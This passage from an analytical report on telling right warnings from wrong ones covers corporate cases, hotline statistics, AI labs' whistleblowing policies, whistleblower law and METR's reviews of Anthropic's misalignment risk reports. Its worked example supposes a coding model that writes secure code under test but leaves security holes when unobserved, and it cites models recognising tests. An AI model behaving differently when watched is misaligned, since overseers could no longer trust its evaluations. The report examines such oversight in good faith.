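| Quick test that could refute it | Madoff, Citigroup | None clearly | Unclear | Cases |
| Independent agreement | Vioxx, Madoff | None clearly | Probably | Cases; probability theory |
| Critics discuss only timing or the person | Madoff | None | Unclear | Cases; indirect share-price data |
| Alarming tone | Vioxx, Madoff | Artemis II, GE | No | Cases |
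| Seniority | Citigroup | Artemis II, Citicorp tower | No, though experience may help | Cases; one hospital study |
| Persistence | All four | Artemis II | Unclear | Cases |
| Personal cost or risk | Citigroup | Citicorp tower | Unclear | Cases |
| Past successes | Vioxx | Crestor, GE | Only a full record helps | Forecasting data |
| Named, not anonymous | All four | All four | Slightly | Hotline data |

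Another reader could reasonably fill in several cells differently, and "wrong" is too simple for some of the cases. The Citicorp tower may have needed repairs for another reason. GE did mislead investors, though regulators have not confirmed the losses Markopolos alleged.

Eight cases are also far too few to test 13 features. If each feature occurred in four of the eight cases purely by chance, there would be about a 17% chance that at least one appeared in all four right warnings and none of the wrong ones. Since even a perfect pattern in the table could be luck, any pattern is only a reason to collect more data.

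Measured data come closest to separating the right warnings from the wrong ones. Graham gave a ratio for Vioxx but no figures for Crestor, and Markopolos counted options in Madoff's case but had to estimate the cost of future nursing care in GE's. The hospital studies suggest, however, that it would be a mistake to trust only what instruments can measure. In the Melbourne study, a parent's worry predicted admission to intensive care better than any single abnormal vital sign did.

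Persistence looks more promising in the table than it should, because it partly measures how others respond to a warning. People persist when others refuse to listen, and LeMessurier didn't have to keep repeating his warning because the bank acted on it. Personal cost also depends on the response, since an organisation that punishes all dissent will punish people whether they are right or wrong. It mainly shows that the person is sincere, as Coxon's lost equity did.

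An alarming tone doesn't distinguish right warnings from wrong ones. Markopolos sounded alarming both when he was right about Madoff, writing about disguises, and when he was probably wrong about GE, writing about a coming bankruptcy. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, said at the MIT event that many people who warn have "a special talent for burning bridges". That may explain why colleagues stop listening, but a person's manner doesn't affect whether the risk is real.

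### What hotline data show about access and anonymity

In Stubben and Welch's hotline data, managers substantiated second-hand reports more often than first-hand ones, even though most people would trust a witness more than someone repeating a colleague's story. Second-hand reports were 47.7% more likely to be substantiated, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019). Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), which summarizes the research, gives the figure as "nearly twice as likely", so the size of the difference is less clear than its direction.

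One explanation is that people rarely bother to report a petty grievance on someone else's behalf. Witnesses may also stay silent because they took part in the wrongdoing, leaving a colleague to report it.

But managers decided which reports to substantiate, and they may have had the same theory. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) describes follow-up experiments in which managers suspected first-hand reporters of acting in their own interest, but assumed that people pass on only legitimate concerns. The higher substantiation rate for second-hand reports could therefore partly reflect what managers believe. Stubben and Welch also found that companies with more second-hand reports had fewer lawsuits and fines, which is consistent with the reports containing useful information.

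The finding is a good reason not to reject a warning just because it is second-hand. It is much weaker evidence about technical warnings, because many hotline reports are complaints about how someone treated the reporter, and an engineer who has only heard about a cracked part can't say how deep the crack is.

Named reports also deserve only modestly more trust than anonymous ones. Based on NAVEX's median figures for 2025, about 55% of substantiated reports were named, compared with 38% of unsubstantiated ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so knowing that a report is named would raise a 10% chance that it is right to only about 14%.

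Anonymity itself may have little effect on whether investigators substantiate a report. In the median organisation, 71% of online reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of telephone reports, yet investigators substantiated 39% of the online reports and only 33% of the telephone ones. They substantiated 60% of reports that came by other routes, mostly in person, where only 3% were anonymous. That higher rate may be partly because a manager can ask questions at once when talking face to face, and people may also be more willing to report in person when they have a strong case.

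Experience has somewhat better support than seniority. At the Mayo Clinic, the odds that reviewers would confirm a nurse's warning were about 1.8 times as high if the nurse had more than a year's experience. These nurses had also received more feedback, which Rae and Alexander consider essential for developing skill.

### Specific warnings and vague unease

The amount of detail in a warning is not a reliable sign of whether it is right. LeMessurier specified the floor where the Citicorp tower would fail and the yearly chance of a storm strong enough to bring it down, but later analysis contradicted his reasoning. Markopolos's report on GE was also highly detailed. The OpenAI testers who could say only that GPT-4o felt slightly off had noticed a real fault. Nurses at the Mayo Clinic could give a high worry score without stating a reason, and reviewers agreed with most of those high scores.

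Adding detail to a warning makes it less likely to be entirely correct, because every detail has to be true. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a company is hiding large losses and, if it is, a 25% chance that a particular estimate of them is about right. The chance that both claims are true is 10%. A manager who finds a mistake in the figures should ask whether the main claim depends on them. Graham's warning about Vioxx did not depend on his estimate of the number of deaths.

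Detail can also persuade people more than it should. Rae and Alexander describe research in which experts received a lot of detail about one possible cause of failure and little about another. The experts should have treated the lack of detail as a source of uncertainty, but they tended to base their answers mostly on the cause they had read more about.

Investors respond to detail too. *Active Short Selling by Hedge Funds* found that public campaigns by short-selling funds were associated with a fall in share price of about 7% beyond what market movements would explain. The effect came from campaigns that made specific allegations rather than general claims that the shares were overpriced. *Short campaigns by hedge funds* (2026) found no evidence that the funds' public statements were manipulative. Neither result shows that the specific allegations were more often true. GE's shares fell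 sharply on the day of Markopolos's report, long before anyone could have checked his figures.

A specific warning is more useful than a vague one mainly because someone can test it. Suppose a specific warning and a vague one each have a 20% chance of being right, so a manager has no reason yet to believe one over the other. The specific warning can be checked with a test that confirms 90% of right warnings and 10% of wrong ones. If the test confirms it, its chance of being right rises to 69%, and if not, it falls to about 3%. The vague warning can't be tested this way, so its chance stays at 20%.

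Vague unease still deserves attention when it comes from someone whose job provides regular feedback, as nursing does. Rae and Alexander accept that experts may have useful information they can't fully put into words.

### What it means when critics have no answer

If critics have no answer to a warning, the risk may be real, or they may not have looked into it. Boisjoly's managers had little data on how O-rings behaved in the cold, and they would have had just as little if the joints had been safe at 31°F.

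Critics' failure to answer a warning is stronger evidence that the warning is right if they have tried hard to answer it. Suppose a manager gives them an afternoon, and they fail to answer 90% of right warnings and 80% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. Now suppose they have three months, full access to the data and a budget for tests, and they fail to answer 80% of right warnings but only 10% of wrong ones. The ratio is 8, enough to raise a 10% chance of being right to 47%. These figures are invented, but they show why a manager should ask how the critics investigated a warning before asking for their conclusion.

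A good answer also counts for more when it follows serious investigation. NASA's analysis of what would happen if part of the Artemis II heat shield came off was persuasive partly because it followed more than 100 tests. But mistaken answers can also be convincing. Merck's explanation for the heart attacks among Vioxx users sounded plausible until people worked out how effective naproxen would have had to be at preventing them. Rae and Alexander cite the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about choosing between three doors, in which people often find the wrong solution more persuasive than the right one.

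Clarke's test of asking experts to disprove the data can miss the real disagreement. The climate scientist James Hansen predicts a much faster rise in sea level than the United Nations' climate panel does. Clarke told Big Think that Hansen's critics never say his data are wrong, but say he makes "leaps of faith" from the data to the conclusion. Hansen replies that he can't melt Greenland repeatedly. That is a fair reason not to demand an experiment, but it doesn't answer the objection to his reasoning. Bowen's count of defective mortgages could likewise be correct without showing how much money the bank would lose.

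Some people respond to a warning by discussing only its timing or the motives of the person who gave it. The best large-scale evidence on this comes from companies that fought short sellers with lawsuits, investigations and other tactics. Lamont, in *Go Down Fighting*, found that these companies' shares did worse than expected by about 2% a month over the following year, or roughly 21% in total, so attacking short sellers was evidently no sign that a company was sound.

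But Lamont argues that the shares were overpriced because these tactics kept short sellers from trading. He did not measure whether the short sellers' accusations were true, and a company may sue someone whose accusation is false. Short sellers are also usually outsiders, whereas a manager who attacks a colleague's motives may just be angry. The manager's boss should set the remark aside and ask for an answer to the warning.

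## How AI labs should sort internal warnings

Few features separate right warnings from wrong ones in advance, so an AI lab will usually learn more by testing a warning than by debating whether to trust the person who gave it. By late 2026 the leading labs had channels for raising concerns, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to let outside evaluators in. But even OpenAI's reporting policy, which whistleblower advocates considered the most comprehensive among the leading labs, did not require anyone to find out whether a safety warning was right.

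### Reporting policies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI disclosed its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the new version. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed findings on the earlier policy, so it was partly judging how well the company had taken its advice.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report a concern to a manager, to the Compliance team or through its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets the team ask their authors questions. The next step depends on whether the report is about misconduct or AI safety.

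| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaking a law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety rules | Any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society |
| Who handles it | An investigation team with no conflict of interest | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
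| Target dates | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days | None |
| What the reporter hears | The outcome, within legal and privacy limits | That the review has ended, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" |

OpenAI says its review of a safety concern is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. Otherwise it can take the matter to senior leaders, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or a safety committee of the board.

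Compliance could therefore close a warning without learning that it was correct, because people with authority and plenty of information can still be wrong. The leaders who decided in 2025 not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user knew what worried their staff, so a review of this kind might well have found nothing wrong.

An employee who reports that a colleague deliberately skipped a required safety test gets an investigator and a target date, while one who predicts that a model will hurt people gets neither. OpenAI explains that safety concerns take a lot of context to evaluate and that people can disagree about them in good faith. That is a fair reason not to promise that every employee will be satisfied, but it doesn't explain the lack of a deadline or written answer.

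Anthropic's first published policy was much narrower. According to AIWI, it covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. Anthropic wrote it mainly for employees and board members and handled other misconduct under policies that were not yet public.

A channel for reporting rule violations depends heavily on what the rules require, because employees can't report a company for breaking a commitment it has withdrawn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms of Anthropic, including that a later version of its rules dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

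Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in late 2025 and had not explained why, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google's general code of conduct gives employees and contractors several ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Google told the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, about its investigation timeframes and confidentiality rules.

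Four companies told the Future of Life Institute that they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if those people are not certain (*Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

Figures on how often staff use these channels are much harder to find. As of December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to publishing any, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and its January policy doesn't promise to either. Its Compliance team already tracks each concern, so OpenAI could publish yearly totals with little extra work.

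### Legal protection in California and Europe

The Information reported that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, both require whistleblower protections. It also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Amodei has written that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

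Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws did little for the 13 current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

SB 53 goes further. It protects people who report violations of its own requirements or disclose "specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety", according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). OpenAI tells its staff they can take such reports to the California attorney general's hotline without notifying the company. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened other safeguards, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created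 Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

The protection also depends on whom the employee tells. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, explained that California generally protects people who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to the press or a private organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him adding that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

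According to OpenAI's policy for its European staff, EU law may protect people who go public if nobody took appropriate action on an earlier report in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. EU law can also protect former employees, job applicants, suppliers and shareholders.

### Outside evaluators and METR's review of Anthropic

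In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, the research organisation that had analysed the Hugging Face attack, access similar to an employee's. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto its reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

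Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture.

In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will each examine an agreed part of its work and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

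METR's October review of Anthropic gives some idea of what such evaluators can find, although the reviewers worked under older, more restrictive terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report on its own models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

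Anthropic had argued in a report that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed.

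A manager at Anthropic who received a warning about misalignment that August could not have dismissed it by pointing to the company's report. If Anthropic's methods might have missed a serious problem, finding none was weak evidence that none existed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in a test less reassuring. If the risk was low mostly because the models were limited, that reassurance will also weaken as Anthropic builds more capable ones.

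METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in other reviews too. It concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support the claim that its models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). In November it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

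These reviews assess a company's whole argument about risk and don't rule on individual employees' warnings. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess whether its models are aligned. He doesn't list settling disputes among staff, so a lab still needs its own way to do that.

### A seven-step procedure for testing a warning

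Imagine that a lab plans to launch a coding model next week. One researcher thinks that the model writes secure code in tests but leaves security holes in ordinary work, when nothing suggests that anyone is checking. Most colleagues disagree. The lab could handle the warning as follows:

1. Record the claim and what would refute it. The researcher predicts security holes in at least 1 in 50 ordinary tasks, and agrees to drop the claim if 1,000 such tasks produce fewer than five. Both sides write down how likely they think it is that the claim is right.
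2. Estimate the harm and whether anyone could reverse it. The lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that customers have downloaded or remove faulty code from their systems.
3. Find the cheapest informative test. Engineers could give the model 1,000 tasks resembling real work and inspect the code.
4. Choose a temporary limit on the activity. Until the results arrive, the lab could let only its own staff use the model, and have them check its code before running it.
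5. Have someone outside the project decide by a fixed date. The project's leaders supply evidence but don't make the decision.
6. Answer in writing. The researcher gets the decision, the reasons for it, the probability the decision-maker gave the warning, and a description of what would reopen the case.
7. Score the result later. Someone records whether the security holes existed, even if no attacker ever used them.

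A tester who can say only that a model feels off can't write such a precise prediction. OpenAI warns staff that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. When a safety concern is vague, a lab should first assign a colleague to spend a day with the tester collecting examples. If they find nothing that a third person can recognise, the lab has lost two person-days of work.

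The test must be one whose result would probably be different if the warning were right. Repeating the standard security tests on the coding model would be useless, because the researcher already expects the model to pass them. The researcher should therefore help choose the test, and both sides should agree on how to interpret the result before they see it.

The decision-maker should not be responsible for the project's deadline or have argued for its current position. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's office heads, who rule on challenges to their own positions, would not qualify. But independence is of little use without technical knowledge and the power to order tests. NASA gave Danny Olivas that power when he reviewed the Artemis II heat shield. A senior researcher from another team could do the job. The lab should name several such people in advance, because project leaders who have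 to find one during the week of a launch may be tempted to pick someone sympathetic.

How quickly that person must decide depends on what could go wrong in the meantime. OpenAI's 30-minute rule suits severe automated alerts, but a few days would be reasonable for a disputed launch, because the harm can't begin until the lab releases the model.

AI labs can check whether a warning they acted on was right far more easily than engineers can. A lab that delays a launch and retrains the model can keep an exact copy of the old version and test it months later. Nobody could do that with the original joints in the Citicorp tower. The lab should also retest some of the models it launched over an objection, because customers may not notice a security hole for years.

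### When to check first, halt or carry on

Suppose the lab gives the researcher's warning a 10% chance of being right. If it is right, launching will cause $50 million in harm. Halting the launch would prevent that harm but cost $10 million. The engineers' check costs $1 million, and would catch 80% of real problems and wrongly flag 10% of sound models.

If a lab receives 100 warnings like this one and 10 are right, the check flags 8 of those 10 and misses 2. It also flags 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so the lab halts 17 launches. The table compares the costs of checking first, ignoring every warning, and halting every launch.

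| Policy | Cost of checks | Cost of halts | Harm | Total | Average per warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 5 |
| Halt every launch | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Check, and halt if the check finds a problem | 100 | 170 | 100 | 370 | 3.7 |

Checking first has the lowest expected loss, even though 9 of the 17 halts are unnecessary, because the result changes what the lab should do. A positive result raises the chance that the warning is right from 10% to 8/17, or 47%, and a negative one lowers it to 2/83, or about 2.4%. The threshold for halting is 10/50, or 20%, so the lab should halt after a positive result and continue after a negative one.

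The ranking depends on *p*, the probability that the warning is right. The expected loss is 50*p* from ignoring the warning and 10 from halting. Checking first has an expected loss of 2 + 17*p*, which is the sum of 1 for the check, 10 × (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)) for halts and 50 × 0.2*p* for missed problems.

| Chance that the warning is right | Ignore | Halt | Check first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
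| 5% | 2.5 | 10 | 2.85 | Ignore |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 3.7 | Check first |
| 30% | 15 | 10 | 7.1 | Check first |
| 50% | 25 | 10 | 10.5 | Halt |

Checking first has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the warning is correct is between about 6% and 47%. Nobody at a lab is likely to know the true probability, but two managers who estimate it at 10% and 40% can still agree to check first.

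The size of the harm can also change the ranking. At a probability of 10%, checking is worthwhile once the harm exceeds about 34. Above 365, the lab should halt without waiting for the check, because the check misses a fifth of real problems. If the harm were 500, the average loss after a clean result would still be about 12, more than the loss of 10 from halting. A lab that fears a catastrophe therefore needs a much more sensitive check before it can rely on a clean result.

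These figures assume that no harm occurs during the check. Suppose the lab has already launched the model, and a real problem has a one in four chance of causing the full harm before the engineers finish. In 8% of cases, the problem is real and the check would catch it, so this risk adds 0.08 × 0.25 × 50, or 1, to the average cost. A temporary limit that prevents this harm is worth imposing if it costs less than 1.

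### Competition and tactical complaints

Labs worry that if they stop for every warning, less careful competitors will overtake them. Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this is "hugely more effective" if the company doing it is "at the frontier".

A lab can include lost influence in the harm from a halt. In the example, if that harm rises from 10 to 18, the expected harm from checking first is 5.06, slightly more than the 5 from ignoring the warning. Lost influence can therefore justify carrying on, but someone outside the project should estimate the harm, since the project's leaders have a reason to exaggerate it. The outsider should also look for a less harmful option than a halt. If the lab could fix the security holes without delaying the launch, and the harm from doing so was 5,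 the expected harm from checking first would be only 2.85.

Competition is a weaker argument against checking a warning than against pausing work, because the lab can often run the check while other work continues. It is also a poor reason to refuse the person who raised the warning a written answer or to keep no record of it.

Making it easy to raise concerns could bring in many trivial ones, just as Martha's Rule began to attract complaints about waiting times. In the example, if trivial complaints lower the share of warnings that are right from 10% to 5%, checking every warning is worse than ignoring them all.

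A quick first reading would solve much of this problem. Suppose that only 5 of 100 warnings are right, and that a reader can discard 50 of the wrong ones by reading all 100 at a cost of 0.05 each. Of the 50 that remain, 10% are right. Checking those costs 185, which brings the total to 190, compared with 250 for ignoring all 100 warnings and 285 for checking them all. The saving would shrink if the reader also discarded correct warnings, so a second person should reread some of the discarded ones.

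A researcher might also raise a concern to hold up another team's project. The procedure restricts what they can gain, because a warning leads only to a test and perhaps a temporary limit. Only the decision-maker can order a halt. OpenAI does not protect people who raise concerns they know to be false. It should be slow to invoke that rule, since an honest mistake can look like a delaying tactic to the team whose launch is late.

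### Confidential evidence and self-grading

Much of the evidence about a new model is secret, which limits who can judge a warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

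METR had still seen the evidence, and it could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. Labs could do the same for internal warnings. An employee who isn't allowed to see another team's data could at least learn which evidence the decision-maker used and that a named person outside the project had examined it.

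Staff also need to know which outsiders they may consult. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers present the firings as evidence against self-policing. Nolan was more cautious, noting that nobody outside knew what the researchers had shared. Whoever is right, researchers who have to guess what they may share and with whom may not ask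 an outsider to check a worrying result. A written list of approved contacts and topics would reduce the guesswork.

A lab that judges its own staff's warnings may also judge them too harshly. The people who decide whether a warning was right may work for the executives who rejected it, and they can easily call it "inconclusive". Embedded evaluators could help, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to restrain Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators, is only "morally binding", in President Trump's words.

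METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports suggests that METR is willing to disagree in public. But publishing a disagreement doesn't give it the power to stop a launch, so Gyges's point about authority still holds.

Scoring old warnings requires much less authority. Each year an outside evaluator could draw a random sample of closed warnings, including ones the lab rejected, and score them without seeing the lab's verdicts. If a lab closed 200 warnings in a year and the evaluator disagreed with 6 verdicts in a sample of 20, the best estimate would be that 30% of the lab's verdicts were open to dispute, with a plausible range of 12% to 54%. Even the low end would mean about 24 doubtful verdicts that year.
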